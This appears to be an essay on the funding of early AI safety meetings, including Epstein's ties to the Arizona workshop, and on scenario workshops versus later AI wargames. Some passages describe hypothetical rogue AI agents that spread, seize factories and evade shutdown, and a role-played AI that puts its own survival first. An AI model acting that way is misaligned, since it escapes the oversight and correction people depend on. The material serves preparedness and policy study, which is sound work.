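Wallach and colleagues write that their workshops had a "seminal role" in creating a worldwide network of people working on AI safety, which is the largest claim made for any of the projects. A few pages later, they write that the workshops' contribution to the field's developing understanding is "impossible to measure". The second statement is easier to defend, since the field was growing quickly regardless of the workshops.

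The Arizona workshop's influence on the Foresight white paper is easier to trace, because Duettmann cites it. She takes one point from the session on cyberattack, that there was "a current lack of defense strategies". Three of her participants had attended the workshop, but her sources for it are CSER's short web page and the Bloomberg story.

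## Who paid for the meetings

Many of the same people attended these meetings and carried ideas between them. Much of the known funding also came from a small group. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn paid for the Arizona workshop, according to a news report published four days later. Musk had earlier promised $10 million for the research grants that followed the Puerto Rico conference.

The table shows who paid for each meeting and how good the evidence is. Where it says "Not checked", the funder is still an open question, though the conveners may well have named their funders in print.

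| Meeting or programme | Funder | Amount | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, July 2008 | Not checked | Not checked | None yet |
| AAAI panel, 2008–09 | Not checked | Not checked | None yet |
| Puerto Rico conference, January 2015 | Not checked | Not checked | None yet |
| FLI research grants, from 2015 | Elon Musk, later joined by others | $10 million promised by Musk; Open Philanthropy's share and the number of grants not checked | Good: Wallach and colleagues, one of whom attended the conference where Musk made the promise |
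| Hastings Center workshops, from autumn 2015 | FLI | Not checked | Good: the recipients' own report |
| Asilomar conference, January 2017 | Not checked | Not checked | None yet |
| Oxford workshop, February 2017 | Not checked | Not checked | None yet |
| Arizona workshop, February 2017 | Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn | No figure given | Fair: one news report |
| Public debate at the Arizona workshop | Enhanced Education, at least in part | No figure given | Fair: a letter from the host |
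| Foresight Institute meetings, 2017–18 | Not checked | Not checked | None yet |

AAAI's president convened the 2008–09 panel, but that doesn't establish whether AAAI paid for it. The costs were probably modest, since the members worked mostly by email and telephone and met in person once.

### Musk's gift and the grants programme

Musk promised to give FLI money during the Puerto Rico conference. The money was for AI safety research, so it doesn't show who paid to bring the guests there. Wallach and colleagues report that other donors later added to it.

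One of the grants paid for the three Hastings Center workshops. Several donors had contributed to FLI's research funding by then, so it is unclear from this account how much of the Hastings money came from Musk.

Two of the applicants, Bart Selman and Stuart Russell, already knew FLI well. Selman had helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference, and Russell had co-written FLI's research agenda. The field was so small that FLI could hardly have avoided funding people it knew, but researchers without these connections may have found it harder to get FLI's attention.

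### What is known about the Arizona workshop

In March 2017, New Equipment Digest named Musk and Tallinn as the workshop's funders but gave no amounts. Its article quotes two of the three organisers, Horvitz and Krauss, so the information probably came from someone who knew. It doesn't mention whether the university also contributed.

An earlier budget gives a rough idea of what the AI workshop cost. In December 2014 Epstein (2014) exchanged emails with an associate about how to describe a pledge to the Origins Project. The plan they discussed would cost $1.6 million a year and cover ten workshops, three to five public events and a full staff. The pledge would supply an initial $1 million, Arizona State University $300,000, and other donors the remaining $300,000. The total comes to $160,000 per workshop, including a share of the cost of staff and public events. If the AI workshop cost about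 that much, it cost less than 2% of what Musk had promised FLI.

The same email lists "The future of Artificial Intelligence and Cognition" among the provisional topics. It doesn't name the donor or show that the pledge paid for the 2017 workshop. The topic fits the project's 2016 workshop on brains and machines at least as well.

### Epstein's foundation and the public debate

Enhanced Education was a foundation of Jeffrey Epstein's, according to BuzzFeed News, which obtained the Origins Project's accounts through a public records request in 2019. The accounts show that the foundation gave the project at least $250,000, with the last payment dated April 2017, two months after the workshop. All these payments came after Epstein's 2008 conviction for soliciting a minor for prostitution.

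In a letter dated 2 June, Krauss (2017) thanked Enhanced Education for helping to fund the "Great Debate", the public event on the Saturday evening of the workshop. But he then conflated the debate with the closed workshop, writing that the debate had received funding from Musk and Tallinn, giving it the workshop's title, and describing 40 experts "playing out" scenarios.

Several phrases in Krauss's letter, including the description of the two funders, match the March news report almost word for word. The letter therefore doesn't independently confirm that Musk and Tallinn paid, although Krauss, as director, would presumably have corrected a name he knew to be wrong. It also doesn't make clear whether Enhanced Education paid only towards the debate or contributed to a common budget for the whole weekend. Krauss had a reason to describe the foundation's help generously, because he wrote the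 letter to recommend someone connected with it.

The payment of April 2017 doesn't settle the matter, because BuzzFeed News doesn't report what it was for. It could have been for the debate, but the project had other uses for the foundation's money. In his letter, Krauss mentions a "very generous donation" for a new prize for postdoctoral researchers. On 8 February, 16 days before the workshop, Krauss also emailed Epstein to ask for $20,000 for two undergraduate research awards (*The Undergrad Origins Research Award Program*, Krauss 2017). He reminded Epstein of an earlier gift of $100,000 for ten such projects, but didn't mention the workshop.

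Suppose Epstein gave $250,000 in total, including the $100,000 for undergraduates. The university later returned $25,000 that the project hadn't spent. That leaves a rough upper limit of $125,000 for everything else the Origins Project did with his money in more than six years, including the debate and possibly the new prize. Even if some of it reached the workshop, Epstein's share was probably small.

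Krauss told NPR that Epstein's foundation had paid for a 2006 conference on gravity in the US Virgin Islands, according to Michigan Public's *Epstein used his ties to Nobel laureate scientists* (2026). According to the same story, the Justice Department's files indicate that Epstein also funded a 2011 conference, organised by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, on "future disasters" that might arise from growing populations and new technologies. There is no comparably direct statement about the Arizona workshop's funding.

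### The university's account

Arizona State University told BuzzFeed News that it returned the $25,000 to Enhanced Education after the Origins Project closed in 2018. It also returned about $460,000 to the financier Leon Black and his wife, Debra, at their request. A spokesperson said the university believed it had closed "all connections to Epstein and his affiliated entities".

The Blacks had given the project much more than Epstein had. A university spokesperson confirmed gifts totaling $2 million from them in 2014 and 2015, according to The State Press' *ASU's Origins Project received $2 million from associates of Jeffrey Epstein* (2019). Leon Black gave $1.5 million in two donations and Debra Black gave $500,000. Neither The State Press nor BuzzFeed News connects this money to the AI workshop.

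### What Epstein received

When Krauss forwarded the briefing packet to Epstein, the organisers had already chosen the six scenarios and assigned the teams, so Epstein could not have influenced them by reading it. He might have discussed the workshop with Krauss earlier, but the email contains no sign of it. Forwarding the packet to a donor also doesn't show that he paid for the workshop.

Epstein also joined attendees for an informal meal after the workshop. Shahar Avin, who was there, told BuzzFeed News that Krauss introduced Epstein as "my friend Jeffrey". "We asked him who he was and he wouldn't say," said Avin, who later learned his identity from Wikipedia. Avin's account is good evidence that at least some participants didn't know who Epstein was or that his foundation had helped to fund the debate.

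Krauss told NPR that Epstein had contacted him after leaving jail in 2009 and said he no longer wanted to make money, only to support science. Krauss believed him. Michigan Public reported that Peter Woit, a senior lecturer in mathematics at Columbia University, saw "reputation laundering" in much of what Epstein did after 2006. A donor can improve his reputation by being seen with scientists, even if he chooses none of the topics or guests.

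### Did the donors shape the Arizona agenda?

Tallinn had more opportunity than any other known donor to shape the workshop, because he helped fund and organise it and also took part. The Origins Project's *Artificial Intelligence Adverse Outcomes & Teams* (2017) lists him on the red teams for financial markets and for the runaway scheduler.

Tallinn also had ties to five organisations that supplied seven of the 29 participants, including him, and two of the six chairs. Besides co-founding CSER and FLI, he gave money to the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was an early backer of OpenAI, according to *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020). Kahn doesn't date all the gifts, and some may have come after the workshop. But anyone inviting people who studied catastrophic AI risk in 2017 would have had to draw on the same few organisations,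 whoever was paying.

Musk had a smaller part. Arizona State University's Origins Project credits him as one of several contributors to the war scenario, but he did not attend in person.

The choice of scenarios is better evidence than these connections. Kahn describes Musk and Tallinn as known for their fear that superhuman AI might destroy humanity. Yet four of the six scenarios were about people or states using AI against each other, and the intelligence explosion was only a secondary topic in a fifth. If the donors wanted a workshop about superintelligence, they didn't get one. But they may have been happy with a broader programme, in which case nobody needed to apply pressure.

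Krauss's remark that some gloomier backers had found Horvitz too positive is the closest thing to a record of pressure from donors, but it is weak evidence. New Equipment Digest paraphrases the remark without naming anyone, and it calls these people "other" backers of the project, which counts Horvitz as one. "Backers" may therefore mean supporters rather than donors. Anyone who wanted a gloomier person in charge got at most Tallinn alongside Horvitz, who remained an organiser and kept telling reporters about the "huge potential" of AI.

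### The case for private money

According to Wallach and colleagues, only a small group of engineers and social scientists worked on AI safety and ethics before the breakthroughs in deep learning. Public funders usually ask established experts which research to support. An agency that consulted the AAAI panel in 2009 would have heard that loss of control was unlikely and that shorter-term problems deserved more attention. A rich individual could instead back the minority who took loss of control more seriously, and by 2015 a good fraction of the experts had moved towards that view.

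Private donors could also act quickly. Musk made his promise during a four-day conference in January 2015, and the first Hastings Center workshop took place that autumn. The programme also paid for work its donors might not have chosen. Wallach suspected that FLI's organisers either knew little about the fields he had found missing in Puerto Rico or didn't consider them a priority, but FLI still funded his plan to include them.

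Tallinn's later giving also suggests interests beyond superintelligence. He gave Faculty AI, a London company, cryptocurrency then worth about $434,000 in January 2018 and another $316,000 worth in March 2020, to fund research on problems of existing systems, such as bias, privacy and lack of transparency. Kahn explains that Tallinn thought making today's systems easier to understand might also make a smarter-than-human system safer to use. So he was broadening his methods more than his aims. His investment company also owned almost 9% of Faculty, so the gifts weren't purely charitable.

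### The case that it narrowed the field

*Jeffrey Epstein E-mails Reveal Depth of Ties to High-Profile Scientists* (Scientific American, 2025) quotes the historian Naomi Oreskes, who argues that research loses integrity when individuals can choose lines of inquiry "simply because they can pay for them". She was writing about Epstein and science in general, not AI meetings. But her objection doesn't depend on a donor's crimes, and it applies at least as well to Musk and Tallinn, who had strong opinions about the subject they were funding.

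There is some evidence that the agenda was narrow. Wallach and colleagues recall that algorithmic bias, in which a system treats some groups of people unfairly, and the transparency of algorithms received little or no attention at the Puerto Rico conference. Within about two years both were central concerns. Biased systems were already affecting people, whereas superintelligence remained hypothetical, so a funder with different interests might have put bias on the programme from the start.

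The donors' preferences can't fully explain the neglect of bias and transparency, though. The first Hastings workshop neglected them just as much, although its organisers had set out to include the fields missing from Puerto Rico. Most people working on AI safety at the time seem to have overlooked these problems, and they might have done so with public money too.

A more lasting problem was that the funders were so closely connected. Five of the six meetings or series held from 2015 onwards had some tie to Musk or Tallinn. They funded the Arizona workshop themselves. Tallinn had co-founded FLI, which held two conferences and paid for the Hastings workshops. The Oxford workshop's two conveners were CSER, which Tallinn had also co-founded, and the Future of Humanity Institute, to which both men gave money. These ties don't show that the two men paid for the Oxford workshop or the FLI conferences,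 but they do mean that someone with a worry neither man shared had few other places to raise it.

Wallach and colleagues recommended that foundations and governments fund as many approaches as possible to building human values into computer systems. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of seeing the value of a neglected topic and funding it. If five funders judge independently, the chance that at least one funds the topic is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Having five funders would help much less if they all relied on the same advisers.

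## What red-team and blue-team discussion can show, compared with later exercises

The donors and the guest list influenced which dangers the Arizona participants discussed, but the format limited what they could learn about them. Each team commented on a scenario once, and then everyone joined an open discussion. Designers of later AI exercises assigned participants roles and had them make new decisions after the situation changed. One of these designers, Shahar Avin, had chaired the propaganda session in Arizona.

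### What scenario planning can and cannot do

In scenario planning, a group works through several possible futures and checks how its plans would fare in each. People from different fields may notice a path to disaster that specialists have overlooked, such as the Arizona red team's idea of hiding an attack's computing inside a video game. They may also find that a plan works only in the future its planners expected. Participants also make useful contacts, since a security researcher who has met a defence official at a workshop knows whom to call in an emergency.

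Discussing scenarios can't establish how probable they are. The Arizona organisers picked six bad outcomes, so the number that seemed plausible is weak evidence of the odds of catastrophe. RAND, an American research organisation, runs similar exercises, and Girven, who works on them, describes their goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

Discussion also can't prove that a defence works. Defenders learn much less when a red team finds no flaw than when it finds a real one they can repair. Suppose a defence has one serious flaw and each of four red-team members has a 25% chance of spotting it. If their chances are independent, the probability that all four miss it is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. If they all had the same training and tend to miss the same things, that probability could be close to 75%.

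Organisers have little evidence on which format to choose. FoAM's *scenario methods*, a page of research notes, quotes a comparison of four ways of building scenarios. Participants got different stories and insights from each method, but the researchers found few studies that evaluated those differences.

### The weaknesses of a single round

No one at the Arizona meeting was assigned to judge whether a proposal would work, and the only recorded verdict on the cyberattack session came from a member of the red team. An umpire could also have been wrong, but would have had to give a reason for siding with either team.

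The teams could also propose moves without accepting their drawbacks. Attackers who want to avoid notice usually have to work slowly, but in a debate they can claim to be both fast and undetected. Suppose an attack needs 1,000 hours of processing and the attackers have broken into 50 computers. At full power they finish in 20 hours. If they use only 2% of each machine to avoid detection, they need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, which gives the defenders much longer to find them by other means.

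The blue team had little chance to improve a plan after hearing it criticised. The instructions Krauss forwarded allowed people to refine their plans at Friday's group meetings, but those came before the main discussions. A defence that failed in its first version might have survived with one change, or the change might have introduced a new flaw.

Vivid stories also seem more likely than they are. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely a deadly flood was anywhere in North America, and others how likely a Californian earthquake was to cause one. The second group gave the higher probability, although every such flood is also a flood in North America. Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll reports asking people before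 the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. They then tended to expect the result they had imagined.

The Arizona procedure did not correct for this. Participants heard a description of a disaster, then spent over an hour thinking about how to worsen it or stop it. Neither team had to argue that it was unlikely. The organisers could have measured the effect by asking everyone, before and after each session, how likely they thought the disaster was.

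Finally, the scenarios came largely from the participants' own homework, and people tend to submit the dangers they already study. A red team can attack a weak defence in the scenario it is given, but it cannot object that the organisers should have chosen a different one.

### Avin's case for role-play

*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) compares nine ways of thinking about the future of AI, including novels, surveys, data trends and video games. Surveys of experts, like the one at Oxford in 2008, record what people think but not why, and all the respondents may be making the same mistake. Meetings of experts from several disciplines give a fuller picture, but they are prone to groupthink and caution. Their scope is also hard to set, because a narrow topic leaves out important dangers and a broad one becomes unmanageable.

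In role-play, people with different knowledge explore a future together by acting as governments, companies or other parties. Avin warned that the result depends heavily on the facilitator and on the players' expertise, since a gap in their knowledge can slow or derail the game. He still thought the method received too little attention.

Avin also wrote that he knew of no participatory exercises on the long-term future of AI. He counted wargames with opposing roles as participatory exercises, but presumably not the Arizona workshop, which he had attended. The workshop's red team argued for a worse outcome but didn't have to act as a particular government or criminal group with its own money, fears and limited information.

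The table compares the Arizona sessions with three later designs. The AI Futures Project runs the last of these and published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves and surpass people by the end of 2027.

| Exercise | Parts people play | Rounds | What determines the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, 2017 | None, only a red and a blue team | One, lasting 85 minutes | Nothing, as the session ends |
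| Intelligence Rising | Usually four teams, as governments and AI companies | Several | The players' choices, with facilitators overseeing the game |
| RAND's "Day After" exercises | Senior government officials | Two, in about two hours | A script written beforehand |
| AI Futures exercises | About a dozen parts, including the AI itself | 30 minutes each, covering a few months | The players' choices, a facilitator and a fixed forecast of AI progress |

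### Intelligence Rising

Avin says his comparison led directly to Intelligence Rising. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, he worked on it with researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities, and they wanted decision-makers to use it to stress-test their own assumptions. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020), Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox describe an early version that they had developed for two years and tried at more than 30 events, each with 3 to 70 people.

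Facilitators had overseen 43 games in four years by the time Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues published *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025). *Seeing the future of AI* (Axios, 2025) summarises the patterns the facilitators noticed. In the games, companies generally ended up racing each other, and often told governments that safety mattered while giving it low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. Misinformation and bias caused problems long before anyone had very powerful AI.

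Participants at the Asilomar conference agreed that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but they gave up nothing by agreeing, so the conference could not have shown whether developers would keep that promise under competition. In the game, a player who runs a company has to keep it while a rival catches up, and many apparently don't.

The pattern may come partly from the rules, though. If a game rewards whoever builds the most powerful system first, players will race in the fortieth game for the same reason as in the first. If some outcome never occurred in 43 independent games, one could be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 7% of such games, since 0.93⁴³ is a little under 5%. More games would narrow that estimate, but they would not show how often the outcome would occur among real governments. The findings also draw on the facilitators' own experience,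 and three of the four people who published them had presented the game in 2020.

### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND has a larger programme. Its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* describes hundreds of simulations for policymakers, companies, academics and foreign partners. In October 2025, Predd, Chessen and Smith published the first report in a series on these simulations, *Infinite Potential*. The next scenario is the closest to Arizona's cyberattack. In it, 10 to 16 people play members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

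In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the government can't tell who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the government learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories. The players then reconsider what to recommend.

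RAND ran this scenario four times in 2025. In every run, the players' advice depended on who they thought had attacked. If they suspected China, they saw an act of war and wanted to deter further moves around Taiwan, but if they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks quickly. A government could hardly do both at once, so the players asked for faster ways to trace an attack. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres.

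All four groups wanted to shut down the infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, how to switch off only some of them, or how to coordinate with the companies that made them. The Arizona packet had only named shutdown switches. The RAND players didn't design one either, but they identified what a government would have to find out first.

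The players also disagreed about how far to go. Ideas for fighting the AI ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Some players thought civilians might help by smashing dangerous machines. Others replied that civilians might also smash equipment needed to end the crisis.

The exercise also can't show whether the players' plan would have slowed the attack, because RAND wrote both turns beforehand and the AI agents spread no matter what the players decide in the first turn. The players can learn only that their plan fits the new facts badly. Most of them were also not the people who would make such decisions. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts and 17 were current or former officials, 11 of whom were in the same group. Jaan Tallinn, who helped pay for the Arizona workshop, also donated to this work,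 though RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

In future runs, Smith and colleagues may give some players a working tool for tracing attacks and see what changes. If those players still spent an hour arguing about China, the tool would be less useful than the first four groups believed. The team also plans to compare different crises. In a biological scenario, for instance, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists early warning systems and better intelligence among the needs. A capability that players ask for in several unrelated crises is probably a safer investment than one they want only once.

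Shamir, van Soest and colleagues later ran an exercise in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing a cabinet each time (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). In the scenario, criminals are using an AI model for cyberattacks, and the government has funded the company that built it. In the first turn, ministers can put pressure on the company. In the second, a rival releases an equally capable model that anyone can download and run, so controlling one company no longer stops the attacks.

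The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They also had to rely on the company's own account of its model's risks. Both problems come from how governments work, and a panel of computer scientists might easily have missed them.

### The AI Futures exercises

In the AI Futures Project's exercises, one player takes the part of the AI. The AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing this role in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Other players were a US president, a chief of staff and a representative of everyone working on AI safety. Adler rolled dice to determine his character's values, and got an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival above the good of humanity. The AI became more capable each round, at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*.

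The dice represent a real uncertainty well, since players can't assume that the AI is either safe or hostile. But the pace of progress is assumed, so the game can't show whether it is realistic. Adler also mentions that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be. The other players might therefore defeat him with a defence that would fail against a real one.

Starting conditions also matter a great deal. The human side won easily in a version where a cautious and competent US government led an international pause, but the AIs won easily in one where China was the cautious and competent country. The designers chose those conditions, and one game of each is too few to estimate any odds.

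The games can still uncover consequences that are hard to foresee. In one, missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres, which made Taiwan more important because it produces most advanced AI chips. If Taiwan adds 3 units of computing power a month to a world stock of 100, its monthly output is 3% of that stock. If an attack leaves only 30 units, the same output is 10%. A government that bombed data centres to make the world safer could therefore make Taiwan more tempting to invade.

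### The same cyberattack in one round and in three

The cyberattack scenario in the Arizona packet shows what extra turns could add. Suppose a government's autonomous software mistakes an exercise for a war, one of the errors the contributors feared. In Arizona's 85-minute discussion, the blue team could propose removing the software, and the red team could reply that it copies itself. Both teams would be right, but the discussion would move on without taking the exchange further.

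A three-turn exercise might have one team playing the country under attack, another playing the government that made the software, and an umpire. Suppose the umpire decides that the software is on 40 computers, that this number doubles every day, and that defenders can clean 50 computers a day. In the first turn, the attacked country must choose between cleaning at once and waiting a day to find out who is responsible.

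| Day | Infected computers if cleaning starts at once | Infected computers if it starts a day later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 30 | 80 |
| 2 | 10 | 110 |
| 3 | 0 | 170 |

A single day's delay is enough to make the defence fail, because once the software is on more than 50 computers, it spreads faster than people can remove it. The delay is also a believable mistake, given how much RAND's players cared about finding the culprit.

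In the second turn, the defenders who waited cut their networks off from the outside world to protect them. The other government now realises what its software has done and decides to send the shutdown signal, but the signal can't get through. Isolation and a shutdown switch are both reasonable countermeasures, yet here isolation stops the switch from working. In the third turn, the government that caused the attack has to persuade its victim to reconnect and accept a message from it, and the victim has every reason to suspect a trick.

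Someone in Arizona's open discussion might have noticed this conflict, but players in the exercise can't avoid it. They learn that the two governments need a trusted way to talk before an accident happens. RAND's players reached a similar conclusion when they asked for a back channel to China.

The umpire's numbers are still guesses. If defenders could clean 100 computers a day, the one-day delay would do no lasting harm, because the number of infected computers would fall from 80 to 60, then 20, then zero. The exercise can show that the cleaning rate matters, but somebody has to measure it on a real network.

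### In defence of the short discussion

Brammer, Vora and colleagues argue in *Designing role-playing games to help AI governance* that roundtables and policy papers are often too slow or vague for AI. Avin, one of the paper's four authors, helped create a role-playing game of this kind, so he has a stake in the conclusion. There is a good case against their view.

Short discussions cover more scenarios in the same time. The Arizona timetable fitted six scenarios into eight and a half hours, while RAND spent about eight hours running one scenario four times. When organisers don't yet know which dangers deserve attention, discussing six scenarios roughly is probably more useful than examining one carefully. Longer exercises may not teach participants much more, either. One player who spent an hour and a half on a similar game and more than six hours on an AI Futures exercise thought the two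 were about equally instructive.

The claim that discussion takes little effort is less convincing. If all 29 Arizona participants attended, an 85-minute session took about 41 hours of their combined time. A two-hour RAND run with 12 or 13 players took about 25 hours, and the players didn't have to prepare. But RAND's staff had to write the scenario, brief the players, take notes and compare the runs, which probably took more time than the players spent.

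The main advantage of discussion is that it needs no model of the world. In an exercise, an umpire has to decide how fast malware spreads or how a government reacts, and if the umpire is wrong, every player can learn the same false lesson. Players may also forget that the umpire was guessing. For the 2017 markets scenario, an umpire would have had almost no evidence on how an adaptive manipulator behaves. In a discussion, a lawyer can object that no court would allow a step, or a physicist can propose an attack that the designers never imagined, without anyone having to rewrite the rules.

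Avin concludes that no method is best for every purpose. Organisers could combine the two formats by using short discussions to choose among many scenarios, then building exercises for those in which timing or another party's reaction decides the outcome. The further workshops Krauss suggested on one or two of the Arizona scenarios would have been a natural place for such exercises.
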